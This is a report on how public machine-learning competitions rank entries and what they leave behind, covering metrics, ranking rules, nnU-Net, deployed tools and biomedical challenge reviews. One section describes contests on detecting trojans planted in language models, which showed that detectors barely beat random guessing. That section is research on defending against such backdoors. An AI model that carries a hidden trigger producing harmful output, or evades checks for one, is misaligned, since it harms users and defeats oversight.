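# Why most public machine-learning competitions produce few lasting outcomes, and what reanalyses of their rankings show

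## How a competition turns entries into a ranking

A machine-learning competition is a public contest in which teams write programs to solve a set problem and the organisers rank the entries by score. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, is the largest platform. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, counts 18.7 million submissions in Kaggle's archive between 2010 and July 2026. Smaller platforms host many more contests. Codabench, which is replacing the mostly academic platform CodaLab, reports 519 new public competitions for 2025.

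Biomedical researchers usually call a competition a "challenge". One challenge may contain several tasks, each with its own data and its own ranking. A challenge on outlining organs in CT scans, for instance, might have one task for the liver and another for the kidneys. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) found 150 challenges in biomedical image analysis up to the end of 2016, containing 549 tasks in total.

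In June 1696 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli published a problem he had already solved, which was to find the curve along which a bead slides fastest from one point to another. He invited others to try it, and five solutions came in. Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, regard this as perhaps the first benchmarking challenge, because contestants had to find an answer that Bernoulli already knew. In 1986 the American defence research agency DARPA adopted the modern form for its machine translation work, with a stated problem, public training data, and scoring against a test set that competitors never see.

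Researchers tend to treat the winner of a challenge as the state of the art and compare new methods with it. How organisers produce the ranking therefore matters, and they make more choices in doing so than a published leaderboard shows.

### From the problem to the prize

Organisers start with a question they can reduce to a number. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single objective metric, a formula that scores an entry's output against the reference answer. If organisers combine several questions into one score, teams may improve on one and neglect the rest. Some questions can't be scored by a formula. When the NFL, the American football league, used Kaggle to ask for rule changes that would make punt plays safer, people had to read and mark the proposals by hand.

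The organisers then divide their data into three parts, which Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, calls the training, validation and test sets. Competitors receive the training set with the correct answers. For a tumour task, that means scans with the outlines specialists drew on them. Competitors can't see the answers for the validation set, but they can submit an entry and learn its score. For the test set, they get neither answers nor scores until the contest is over.

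Organisers use the second and third portions for separate leaderboards. While the contest runs, a public leaderboard shows how each team's entries score on the second portion, and teams use that feedback to revise their programs and submit again. After the deadline, the organisers compute the private leaderboard on the third portion, which decides the final ranking. They keep the two separate because of adaptive overfitting, in which a team that gets feedback from the same data often enough may tune its entry to the quirks of that data.

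On Kaggle, the host chooses how much of the answer file to use for each leaderboard, according to Google's guide for hosts. The split is usually random, except in forecasting contests, where it follows the date (*Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of Packt's handbook for Kaggle competitors). In the traditional format, Kaggle gives competitors all the test inputs together, without marking which ones count towards which leaderboard.

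*Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024* (2024) describes a small contest attached to a machine-learning conference. For a month, contestants could submit up to five sets of predictions a day, which the platform scored against 20% of the answers. Over the next two weeks, they could make three submissions in total, scored against all the answers, and the best of the three determined their final rank. The top three teams won €500, €300 and €200 and a slot to present their work. The final score still included the 20% of answers that contestants had been testing their predictions against for a month. Escalante and colleagues recommend a stricter procedure in which contestants make one final submission, scored on a fresh test set.

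Other organisers keep the sets separate. ARC Prize (2025), a Kaggle contest on the ARC-AGI-2 dataset, planned to run its live leaderboard on one hidden set and to report the prize results once, on another, after the contest closed. In a 2023 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had worked out by the deadline, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings.

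*Performance Manipulation* (2026) covers 28 of Kaggle's "featured" competitions, which offer medium to high cash prizes, held between 2010 and 2021. A typical one drew 1,000 to 3,000 players and offered one to four prizes, worth $10,000 to $70,000 in total. With so many entrants and so few prizes, a tiny difference in score can decide who wins money. Pavão points out that in the Global Wheat Detection contest, three teams shared $15,000, and the third beat the fourth by 0.0001. Organisers may also require winners to meet conditions before they collect their prizes. In *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024), winners first had to publish their code under a licence and supply a fact sheet on their solution.

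### Submitting predictions or submitting a program

Teams submit entries in one of two forms. In the older form, which Yao calls an upload-competition, a team runs its program on its own machines and uploads a file of predictions. In the newer form, which Yao calls a code-competition, the team uploads the program and the organisers run it.

Organisers can learn very little from a file of predictions about the process that produced it. The team's method may work on any new scan, or it may just happen to suit this test set. Since competitors hold the test inputs, they can also study them. Kaggle responded by withholding the test data. Entrants write their code around a few examples, and Kaggle swaps in the real test set when it runs the code. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), who all did the work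 at Kaggle, describe the programs as running on an isolated server with no network connection, so that no hidden test data can get out. Running the code also lets organisers limit or measure each entry's time and memory use.

Keeping the answers secret is difficult because they can leak through the data. Sculley and colleagues recall a contest on detecting signals in radio-telescope recordings, in which the organisers had processed the files in order of class without resetting the timestamps. Competitors found that they could predict the answers from the timestamps alone.

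Kaggle has largely switched from collecting files of predictions to collecting programs. Among the competitions that award medals, it ran 26 upload-competitions and no code-competitions in 2016. In 2024, by Yao's count, it ran 3 upload-competitions and 24 code-competitions. The change matters to anyone hoping to use a winning entry later, because a file of predictions covers only the scans in the test set, whereas a program can at least in principle process a new scan.

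### Scoring an outline

Image segmentation is a good example for explaining metrics, partly because it made up 70% of the tasks that Maier-Hein and colleagues catalogued. Segmenting an image means marking which of its pixels (or voxels, in three dimensions) belong to a given structure, such as a tumour. A specialist normally draws an outline to serve as the reference answer, and the metric measures how close the program's outline comes to it.

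The most common choice is the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap. Write M for the set of pixels in the manual outline and P for the set in the predicted one. The formula, as in *FastSurfer-HypVINN* (2023), a study of brain-scan segmentation, is:

Dice = 2 × |M ∩ P| / (|M| + |P|)

The top line is twice the number of pixels that the two outlines share, and the bottom line is the sum of their sizes. Scores range from 0 for outlines with nothing in common to 1 for identical outlines. If the specialist and the program each marked 100 pixels and 80 of them coincide, Dice is 160/200, or 0.80. Organisers used Dice in 92% of the 383 segmentation tasks in the catalogue.

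Dice depends heavily on the size of the structure. Missing two voxels lowers the score to 0.67 for a four-voxel lesion, but only to 0.9999 for a 10,000-voxel organ. *BIAS* (2019), a reporting guideline for challenges, therefore describes Dice as well suited to large structures such as organs and poorly suited to small pathologies. Dice also doesn't depend on where the errors are, so twenty wrong pixels count the same whether they form a thin rim around the tumour or a blob on the far side of the brain.

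The Hausdorff distance does depend on where the errors lie. *Fully Convolutional Network Ensembles for White Matter Hyperintensities Segmentation in MR Images* (2018) gives the general definition. For outlines made of finitely many points it comes to this, with d(m, p) for the distance between two points:

h(M, P) = the largest value, over all points m in M, of the smallest d(m, p) over all points p in P

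HD = the larger of h(M, P) and h(P, M)

The Hausdorff distance between two outlines is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. Measuring from only one outline can miss large errors. If a program finds only half a tumour, every point it marked lies close to the real tumour, but the far end of the tumour lies a long way from any marked point. A perfect match scores 0, and lower is better.

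One stray pixel can settle the whole score, however, which is why there is a 95% variant, HD95. It replaces the largest nearest-point distance in each direction with the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the distances do not exceed:

HD95 = the larger of h95(M, P) and h95(P, M)

Suppose program X draws an outline within 1 millimetre of the specialist's, except for 1% of its points, which sit in a speck 40 millimetres away. Its Hausdorff distance is 40 and its HD95 is at most 1. Program Y's outline is off by 5 millimetres all the way round, so it scores 5 on both. Y wins on the ordinary Hausdorff distance and X wins on HD95. Which program is better presumably depends on whether a stray speck would do harm in practice, which neither distance measures. In the catalogue, 42% of segmentation tasks use the ordinary version and 5% use HD95.

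Two organisers who both announce HD95, the percentile version of the distance between outlines, might score the same outline differently. *MeshMetrics* (2025) explains that overlap can be counted directly on the pixel grid, but distances between outlines take several further computing steps. According to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), HD95 scores can differ with the method of extracting the boundary. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) lists flawed benchmarking among the consequences of coding errors.

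### From scores to an order

The metric gives each entry a score on every test case, which is a single item such as a scan. The ranking scheme is the full rule that turns these scores into an order. The two main kinds are metric-based and case-based. A metric-based ranking averages each entry's scores over all the test cases and then ranks the averages. A case-based ranking ranks the entries on each test case and then averages each entry's ranks. In both kinds, the average can be the mean or the median (the middle value when the numbers are sorted).

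Of the biomedical tasks that ranked entries on a single metric, 70% used a metric-based ranking and 1% a case-based one. Case-based ranking is more attractive when there are several metrics, because it averages ranks rather than raw values such as a Dice score and a distance in millimetres, which can't sensibly be averaged together. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022) describes such a scheme for a challenge on segmenting the cochlea and vestibular schwannoma, a tumour. The organisers ranked the teams separately on each test case, for each structure and each of two metrics, then averaged all the ranks. Tied teams shared the better rank. *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers of a lymph node challenge used a similar scheme and published it before the contest began.

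A small invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Three entries, A, B and C, receive these Dice scores on five test cases:

| Entry | Cases 1 to 4 (each) | Case 5 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.8 |

A wins on the mean, but B wins on the median because a single bad result doesn't move the middle value. B also wins the case-based ranking. It comes first on four cases and third on the last, for an average rank of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/5, or 1.4. A comes second four times and first once, for an average rank of 1.8.

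All of these results are calculated correctly. The mean reflects how badly B failed on the fifth scan, while the ranks record only that B came last there. A hospital that wants to run the program unattended would probably prefer A. A hospital where a radiologist checks every outline and redraws the bad ones might save more time with B.

In case-based ranking, the order of two entries can also depend on which other teams enter. Suppose three more teams join, with constant scores of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. They lose to A on every case and to B on the first four, but all three beat B on the fifth, where B drops from third place to sixth. B's average rank becomes 2.0 while A's stays at 1.8, so A wins, although neither A nor B has changed. This can't happen when entries are ranked by mean score, because the order of two entries then doesn't depend on the others. Pavão checks the common ranking rules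 for this and other properties and finds that none of the rules has them all.

Some results may be missing because a program crashes on a scan or a team leaves one out. If the organisers ignore gaps and average the remaining results, B can withhold its fifth result, raise its mean from 0.78 to 0.85 and overtake A. If they enter a gap as 0, the worst possible Dice score, B's mean falls to 0.68 and it drops below C. In a case-based ranking, the natural rule is to give the missing entry last place on that case. B was already last on the fifth case, so withholding that result gains it nothing.

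The Hausdorff distance has no fixed worst value that organisers can assign to a missing result. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* mentions using a penalty equal to the largest distance within the image. Whichever rule organisers choose, competitors need to know it in advance. Under *BIAS*, organisers should report how they handle ties and missing results.

### Measuring how firmly the order holds

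To say how far two rankings agree, researchers mostly use Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of entries and check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. Where there are no ties:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the example, the mean ranking is A, B, C and the median ranking is B, A, C. They agree on two of the three pairs, A against C and B against C, and disagree on A against B, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

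Tau gives every pair the same weight. If the two rankings had agreed on the winner and swapped second and third place instead, tau would still have been 0.33. The winner can therefore change even when tau is fairly high, so it helps to check separately whether the winner stayed the same.

The ranking could also depend on which test cases were used. The simplest check is to leave one case out and rank again. Without the fifth case, B wins by the mean, 0.85 to 0.80, but A still wins if any one of the other four is left out.

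The bootstrap is a more thorough version of the same idea. It draws five cases at random from the five test cases, putting each one back before the next draw, so a case can appear several times or not at all. It then ranks the entries on this redraw and repeats the process many times. In the example, the result can be calculated exactly. Each draw misses the fifth case with probability 0.8, so all five miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. B then has a mean of 0.85 and wins. If the fifth case appears even once, B's mean is 0.78 or lower and A wins. A therefore stays first in about 67% of redraws. In about 6% of redraws, the fifth case appears three or more times and B also drops below C.

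In the same redraws, B keeps first place about 94% of the time when entries are ranked by median and about 74% of the time when they are ranked by average rank. The example was built with one freak result, so these figures don't show that the median is steadier in general. Maier-Hein and colleagues found the mean more stable when they recomputed the rankings of real challenges from 2015.

Organisers now sometimes run this check themselves. The CrossMoDA team drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from its 137 test cases, applied its ranking scheme to each, and used Kendall's tau to compare each resulting ranking with the official one. A bootstrap sample of that size contains about 63% of the distinct cases on average. Few challenges have had that many test cases. The median for the biomedical tasks up to 2016 was 20.

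The 67% in the example describes how the order varies when one resamples the five scans, not the probability that A is the better program. The bootstrap assumes that these scans are a fair sample of those the program would later be used on. If all five came from one hospital, every resample contains only that hospital's scans and can't show how the order might change at other hospitals.

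## What a competition can leave behind, and how often it does

A lasting outcome of a competition is a method, tool, dataset, benchmark or finding that people still use after the competition ends. Being available is not enough, because nearly every competition leaves a final ranking on a web page and some files on a server, and these may stay there unopened for years.

Each kind of outcome needs its own evidence. A winning method lasts if other researchers use it on their own problems, which should show in later papers and contests. To retrain it on a different organ, they need the training code as well as the finished program. A tool lasts if people outside the contest use it in their daily work. A dataset can outlast every entry if researchers keep testing new methods on it, which makes it a benchmark. A finding can be negative, for example that a problem is much harder than people had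 assumed.

Competitions also teach people skills and help some of them get jobs. These benefits fall outside the definition, and they are hard to measure because nobody knows what those people would have done otherwise. But organisers often mention them, and they are probably a large part of what many competitors gain.

### Insight and deployment challenges

Which of these outcomes to expect depends on what the organisers set out to learn. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Mendrik and Aylward, 2018) proposes dividing challenges into two types. Organisers run a deployment challenge to find out whether any entry solves the problem well enough to use, and an insight challenge to find out which kinds of method look promising for a class of problems, and why.

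*A Framework for Challenge Design* (Mendrik and Aylward, 2019) sets out what each type requires. In a deployment challenge on outlining brain tissue in MRI scans, for example, the organisers first list whatever might affect the result in practice, such as the scanner settings, the patients' ages and the habits of the people who draw the reference outlines. They then take a large random sample that covers this variation, choose a metric that reflects a clinical requirement, and hold some data back for a private leaderboard. They use the held-back data to test whether an entry is good enough, because even the top-ranked entry may not be.

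A statistically significant improvement does not necessarily make a practical difference. Mendrik and Aylward give the example of a slightly better estimate of a tumour's boundary, which may not allow doctors to reduce the safety margin they irradiate around it.

In an insight challenge, the organisers can deliberately pick a few cases, perhaps difficult ones, or use data they already have. The leaderboard is then only a rough estimate of how the entries compare, and most of the value comes from analysing them afterwards. Organisers might look for what the methods in the top quarter of entries have in common. A challenge on aligning medical images, for instance, showed the usefulness of mutual information, a statistical measure of how much information one image contains about another.

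An insight challenge can therefore succeed even if nobody runs the winning program, as long as people learn something from the entries. It fails if the organisers publish a ranking and do no further analysis. A deployment challenge succeeds if the winning program works on new patients and people then use it. A clear negative result is also useful, although it leaves no tool.

Mendrik and Aylward think most medical imaging challenges so far have had insight designs, mainly because random samples with reliable reference answers are expensive and raise ethical problems. Problems arise when people read the leaderboard of such a challenge as a test of which program is ready for hospitals.

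### What 241 biomedical challenges left available

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviews biomedical image analysis challenges held between 2018 and 2023. The December 2025 version covers 241 challenges with 458 tasks, and a revised version gives the totals as 249 challenges and 458 tasks.

Thirty screeners took part, and two of them went through each challenge independently. They worked mainly from challenge websites, papers and registered design documents. A senior screener then compared the two sets of answers and settled any disagreements. These are the results that bear most directly on what a challenge leaves behind:

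| What the screeners recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Challenge was new | 71% |
| Challenge was in its fifth or a later edition | 5% (6% in the revised version) |
| Teams could still submit after the official end | 31% |
| Challenge had some associated publication | 66% |
| Median time from opening to the challenge paper | 1.6 years |
| Median number of test cases per task | 102 |
| Dataset was publicly available | 81% |

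The 5% figure on editions shows that few challenges in this period had been running long enough to track progress over many years. It is not a survival rate, because a yearly challenge that started in 2021 could not have reached its fifth edition by 2023.

Late submission lets researchers have a new method scored against the same hidden answers as the original entries. Once organisers stop accepting entries, later researchers can't make that comparison unless the organisers release the answers. By this measure, fewer than a third of the challenges stayed open as benchmarks.

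Of the challenges, 57% had a paper about the challenge and 25% had a paper about its data. Since 16% had both, 66% had at least one and about a third had neither. The slowest challenge paper came out 6.6 years after the challenge opened, so some of the missing papers may still appear.

Test sets have grown. The median task had 102 test cases, compared with 20 in the tasks up to 2016 that Maier-Hein and colleagues catalogued, but sizes ranged from a single case to 47,227.

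#### Whether anyone may use the data

Access conditions varied among the datasets described as publicly available. Users had to register for 38% of them and get the organisers' approval for 20%. Another 9% had restrictions such as limits on where or when people could use them. Access that depends on approval may not last, because the researcher who grants it may finish a thesis and leave.

The licences are often unclear as well. Reinke and colleagues found an unambiguous licence for only 41% of tasks. Among the 398 tasks with standard licences or licensing information they could interpret, 80% had some inconsistency in access or licensing. That figure includes mild cases, such as a restricted dataset that also requires registration. In more serious cases, a company's lawyers would probably advise against building a product on the data. For 20% of these tasks, different sources stated conflicting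 licences for the same dataset, and for 16% the screeners could find no licence.

Of the tasks, 8% displayed a licence but no longer had the data available, for example because the challenge had ended or its platform had shut down. This is the study's clearest measure of outcomes that were lost outright. It likely underestimates the total data loss, because it counts only datasets with a declared licence.

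Few of the tasks in the study can have had the large, representative sample that Mendrik and Aylward ask for when a challenge is meant to answer a deployment question. The median task drew its data from one centre and two devices. In 49% of tasks, the organisers did not report how they had selected the cases. About 70% of tasks used data from the United States, and 1% used data from Africa.

Reinke and colleagues did not measure whether anyone reused the data or methods later. Their closest measure is citations, with a median of 20 a year for challenge papers and 22 for data papers. This suggests researchers notice the published challenges, but a paper can be cited by someone who trained a model on the data or by someone who only mentioned the challenge in passing. Other researchers can't easily follow up the individual challenges, because the team has kept its screening table private to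 avoid exposing particular organisers.

### A winner that other researchers kept using

The best-documented success is nnU-Net, a program for segmenting medical images that won the 2018 Medical Segmentation Decathlon. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge in detail.

The organisers wanted to know whether one method could handle many different segmentation problems. In the first phase, they released training data for seven tasks, including brain tumours, the prostate and the pancreas. In the second, they added three "mystery" tasks, on colon cancer, the spleen and the vessels of the liver. Each team had to submit one solution that could learn all three without changes to its architecture or settings. Of 180 registered teams, 31 completed the first phase and 19 the second, and nnU-Net came first in both.

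nnU-Net uses the U-Net, a neural network design that more than half of the teams also chose. What set it apart was that it configured itself. It analysed the training data for each task and decided automatically how to prepare the images, how to arrange the network and how to clean up the output. A researcher with a new segmentation problem could give it labelled scans and get a reasonable program back, with no need to work out the settings by hand.

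According to Antonelli and colleagues, nnU-Net competed in 53 further segmentation tasks in the two years after the challenge and won 33 of them. Other teams adopted it too. Nine of the top ten entries in a 2020 challenge on COVID-19 lung scans built on nnU-Net, as did nine out of ten challenge winners that year.

*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), the paper that presents nnU-Net, reports an earlier tally of 29 new best results in 49 tasks across 19 datasets. Ten of those datasets came from the Decathlon, whose training data the developers had used to build the method. The other nine better test whether it works on new problems, because the developers applied it to them without further tuning.

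nnU-Net is still in use. *TriALS* (2026) describes a challenge to find liver lesions in CT scans taken without contrast dye, in which 12 of the 14 submissions used nnU-Net as their backbone.

Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, tested whether researchers who stayed with nnU-Net were overlooking better methods. They trained 19 models, including several versions of nnU-Net, on six public datasets with the same type of graphics processor. Most of the methods published since 2018 failed to beat the original nnU-Net. On a dataset of kidney tumours, the original nnU-Net reached an average Dice score of 0.860. Three newer designs based on transformers, the type of network behind large language models, scored 0.759, 0.813 and 0.846. A few methods did better, among them MedNeXt, at 0.883, and an enlarged nnU-Net, at 0.887.

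Isensee and some of the co-authors built nnU-Net, so they had an interest in the result. They may also know better than others how to make it perform well, although the developers of most of the rival methods had also built on the nnU-Net framework. The comparison would be more convincing from an independent team. Still, competing teams want to win and continue to choose nnU-Net, which also supports the result.

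In the same study, Isensee and colleagues tested Auto3DSeg, a rival framework that is also meant to configure itself and that won several challenges in 2023, including one on kidney tumours. They ran three of its models as supplied, and none reached the level of the original nnU-Net. They improved the results by following an official tutorial and changing settings by hand, but still did not match nnU-Net. They accept that experts can get Auto3DSeg to win. Wins that depend on expert work are a poor guide for someone who just wants to download a program and use it.

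Some challenge datasets have also stayed in use after they stopped being useful for comparing methods. Isensee and colleagues compared the differences in score between methods with the variation in a single method's score across five splits of the data. On BTCV, a popular set of 30 abdominal scans, the variation within a method was larger. On the BraTS brain tumour data, 17 of the 19 models scored between 0.902 and 0.915, so the scores barely separated them. Researchers have still used both datasets to claim that new methods are better, so a dataset's continued use doesn't show that it is still suited to that purpose.

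### Winning entries in working tools

Some winning entries end up in practical use. Reinke and colleagues mention MammoScreen, a product for reading mammograms that grew out of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge and was cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

More examples come from DrivenData, a company that runs competitions on social and environmental problems. Its co-founder Greg Lipstein collected them in the blog post *Life beyond the leaderboard*, and three of them illustrate the work involved.

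In one competition, teams matched overhead photographs of beluga whales to known individuals, so that US agencies could monitor endangered populations. The conservation group Wild Me put the winning solution into its platform for identifying animals and later extended the approach to dolphins and lions.

In another competition, teams forecast disturbances that geomagnetic storms cause in the Earth's magnetic field. These disturbances can disrupt GPS and power transmission. A combination of the top solutions had 30% less error than a government benchmark model. Researchers at the US agency NOAA then worked with one of the winners to build the top two models into the agency's system, which publishes predictions in real time.

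The third competition was about recognising wildlife in camera-trap footage. The best entry was over 95% accurate, but DrivenData still had to work with the winner and several conservation partners to simplify and adapt it. The resulting application can be used without programming. It has more than 350 users and has processed over a million images and videos.

In all three cases, after the prizes had been awarded, an organisation with a use for the program did the further work needed to turn the entry into the tool.

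In Lipstein's other examples, the link between the contest and the outcome is less direct. A contest on counting fish in video from fishing boats helped persuade companies to invest, though the later products did not necessarily contain the winning code. Training data from a contest on mapping buildings in Africa was used to train a model that the World Health Organization used for emergencies. Several contest datasets became standard tests in a software library for satellite images. The World Bank hired a data scientist from the Philippines who had come fifth in its contest on predicting poverty.

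#### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

These cases show that competitions can produce useful tools, but not how often they do. Lipstein names 14 competitions that led to something, but doesn't say how many DrivenData has run in its more than ten years. Those 14 would be half of the total if it had run 28, but a tenth if it had run 140. Lipstein acknowledges that sometimes "nothing else happens", but the list includes none of those competitions.

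Adding the total would only partly help. Someone would also have to check every competition that isn't on the list, because a platform may not hear that a former client is still using a model or that another has dropped one. The share of successes would also be much higher if a published paper or a single hire counted than if only a tool in regular use did. Even for the camera-trap application, it's hard to know whether the partners would have got something similar by hiring a good engineer.

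The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which has run imaging challenges on Kaggle for years, gave a similar account of its programme in 2026. In RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard*, the organiser Errol Colak points to large multinational datasets with expert labels, which remain available to researchers, and to open-source code from the top entries. Felipe Kitamura, whose team came third in a 2017 contest on estimating children's bone age, describes testing the team's model on patients at a Brazilian hospital, with favourable results. Kitamura says the contest led to a job running a radiology practice's AI team.

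The article is less positive about clinical use. Kitamura and Ian Pan, a radiology resident who won the 2018 pneumonia contest, both expressed some disappointment that there hadn't been more progress by now. Pan blames "so many barriers to implementation" and, in part, the contests' narrow aims, since a program that detects only one urgent finding mostly helps decide which scans a radiologist should read first. Their disappointment carries some weight because both did well in the challenges, and they expressed it in a society's article promoting its own challenges. But these are only two people's opinions, and the article gives no count of the winning models that reached hospitals.

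### Two NeurIPS contests and their aftermath

Outside medicine, the most detailed retrospective in this report covers a 2023 contest on machine unlearning at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Suppose people ask a company to delete photographs it has used to train a model. The company could retrain the model from scratch without the photographs, but that may be very expensive. Unlearning methods try to get close to the same result by adjusting the existing model.

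*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a Kaggle competition that 1,121 teams entered. Each team had to take a model that estimates age from faces and make it forget some of its training photographs in no more than about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

The organisers had to invent a way to score this. For each photograph, they compared 512 models that had supposedly forgotten it with 512 that had been retrained without it. They recorded how confident each model was in the correct answer for that photograph. Then they searched for the rule that best separated the two groups by confidence, such as "above this threshold, guess that the model has unlearned". If even the best rule did little better than guessing, the forgetting had worked. They expressed the result as a number, ε:

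ε = the larger of log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)

FPR and FNR are the rates at which the rule mistakes each group for the other, and δ is a small fixed allowance. Ignoring δ, a rule that is wrong half the time in both directions has an ε of log(0.5/0.5), which is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, ε is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. An entry earned fewer points for a photograph as ε rose, and the organisers averaged these points over all the photographs. They then reduced the score if the model was less accurate than a retrained one, because a method could otherwise "forget" by wrecking the model.

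Afterwards, the organisers tested seven of the top eight entries more thoroughly, leaving out the fifth-placed entry because they couldn't reproduce it. Several of the seven beat the existing methods from the research literature. Triantafillou and colleagues call this substantial progress, but caution that competitors had spent weeks improving their entries on this metric, while the older methods may have been designed for other goals.

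They therefore tried the methods on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, with either the original settings or light tuning. This time only some of the contest entries beat the existing methods. Some of the top entries did worse than a very simple older method, which gives the examples to be forgotten random labels and trains on them. The organisers note that more tuning might have changed the order. But performance with little tuning is a sensible way to judge which methods will last, since most people who try a method won't spend weeks adapting it.

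The contest also left a scoring method and a set of ideas for others to examine. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a later comparison of unlearning methods, cites the forum write-ups of six of the top seven teams. These citations show that researchers followed up on the contest, but they are not evidence that any company deletes data this way.

Another NeurIPS contest in 2023, on detecting trojans, had a mostly negative result. Trojans are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model so that a particular input makes it produce a chosen harmful output. Competitors received a language model with planted triggers and the harmful outputs, and had to identify the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, who took part, report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that the top methods recovered the real triggers about as well as a baseline that sampled sentences at random. *Evaluating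 and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives scores of 0.167 for its best run and 0.14 for the random baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yet many teams did very well on the contest's other metric, which measured whether their guesses produced the harmful output. The planted trigger turned out to be only one of many inputs that lead a model to the same output. This is useful to anyone who hopes to show that a model is clean by searching for triggers. The contest therefore did rather well as an insight challenge, though not as a deployment challenge, since it produced nothing ready to use.

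The problem has stayed hard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a long series of contest rounds on detecting poisoned models. In an October 2024 round on language models, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition in which teams had to identify triggers in forecasting models, and names the 2023 NeurIPS contest as the only earlier one with a similar task.

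Other retrospectives from outside medicine focus more on the contest than on what came after it. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025), on a contest to simulate physical systems, reports that nine submissions beat the machine-learning baseline and that the top one also beat the physical baseline. In a related contest on power grids, the organisers saw benefits for participants' skills and visibility, but found that the solutions remained "highly use-case specific" (*Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025)), which is an obstacle to adoption.

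### How far the word "most" holds

Whether most competitions leave little behind depends on which outcomes one counts. Most of the biomedical imaging challenges that Reinke and colleagues reviewed left a paper or a dataset. About two-thirds had a publication, and about four-fifths of the datasets were at least nominally public. But most stopped scoring new methods after they officially ended, since only 31% accepted late entries.

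Those figures all describe what was available. Use is what makes an outcome lasting, and there is much less evidence about it. nnU-Net's adoption is well documented, but it is one method, and people tracked it because it had won. The deployed tools are examples that their promoters selected, and the evidence about careers is anecdotal. None of these sources starts with a complete list of competitions and checks which winning methods or tools people were still using some years later.

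Indirect evidence suggests that adoption is rare. If nine out of ten challenge winners in 2020 built on nnU-Net, few other winning methods can have been spreading widely in medical segmentation at the time. Organisers of biomedical competitions held in 2021 judged only 11% of the problems solved. But a team that builds on nnU-Net may add an improvement that others copy, and a competition can leave a good dataset even if its problem remains unsolved, so neither figure measures how often competitions produce lasting outcomes.

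Kaggle has unusually rich data for counting how often competitions leave something behind. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, analysed 15 years of competitions using the platform's metadata, millions of pieces of shared code and its discussion threads. They found that the community has grown steadily and picks up new techniques quickly. Such records are good for studying what competitors do on the platform, but they are much less likely to show whether a host put the winning model into service or later switched it off.

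The claim that most competitions produce few lasting outcomes is plausible for methods and tools, but nobody has properly tested it. For papers and public datasets in biomedical imaging, the claim is wrong unless "lasting" also means that people keep using them, and it is unknown how many remain in use.

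## What happened when biomedical challenge rankings were recomputed

Researchers who adopt a winning method, or compare their own with it, rely on the ranking to identify a good one. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) recalculated rankings from the scores of real challenges under slightly different but equally ordinary rules, and found that the winner often changed.

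The paper is the journal version of *Is the winner really the best?* and has two parts. One reviews how organisers designed and reported the 150 challenges held by the end of 2016. The other recalculates the rankings of 56 segmentation tasks from 2015.

Some figures in the review differ slightly from those in the preprint by Maier-Hein and colleagues. The median task reported 64% of the relevant information according to the preprint and 62% according to the review. Among tasks that ranked entries on a single metric, the share with a metric-based ranking was 70% in the preprint and 76% in the review. The main results of the recalculation are the same in both versions. The *Author Correction* by Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2019) only fixes misaligned values in a table column.

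### What organisers reported

For the review, the team searched Kaggle, two platforms for biomedical challenges and the websites of the main conferences. They listed 53 things a reader might need to know about a challenge, such as who drew the reference outlines. Two people independently looked for each item, and a third settled disagreements.

The median task reported 62% of the list, with a range from 21% to 92%. Coverage was good for basic facts and poor for many of the details that affect a ranking:

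| Item on the list | Share of tasks reporting it |
|---|---|
| Metrics | 96% |
| Number of test cases | 77% |
| How the ranks were computed | 36% |
| How annotators were to mark the test cases | 34% |
| Why the organisers chose these metrics | 23% |
| What happened to missing results | 18% |
| Whether teams could use other training data | 16% |
| Whether the organisers' own colleagues could compete | 6% |

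The 36% of tasks that reported how they computed ranks is less worrying than it looks, because only 39% published a final ranking. It is more troubling that only 16% reported their rules on additional training data. A team that trained on thousands of private scans may beat a team with a better method, and readers of most challenges couldn't tell whether using private data was allowed.

The review covers what organisers wrote down, which may be less than what they did or told competitors. Organisers reported noticeably less for challenges that had only a website than for those with a published paper.

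Designs also varied widely. Organisers used 97 different metrics, about half of them in only one task, and combined several metrics into a final rank in ten different ways. This variation was a good reason to check how much the results depended on the organisers' choices.

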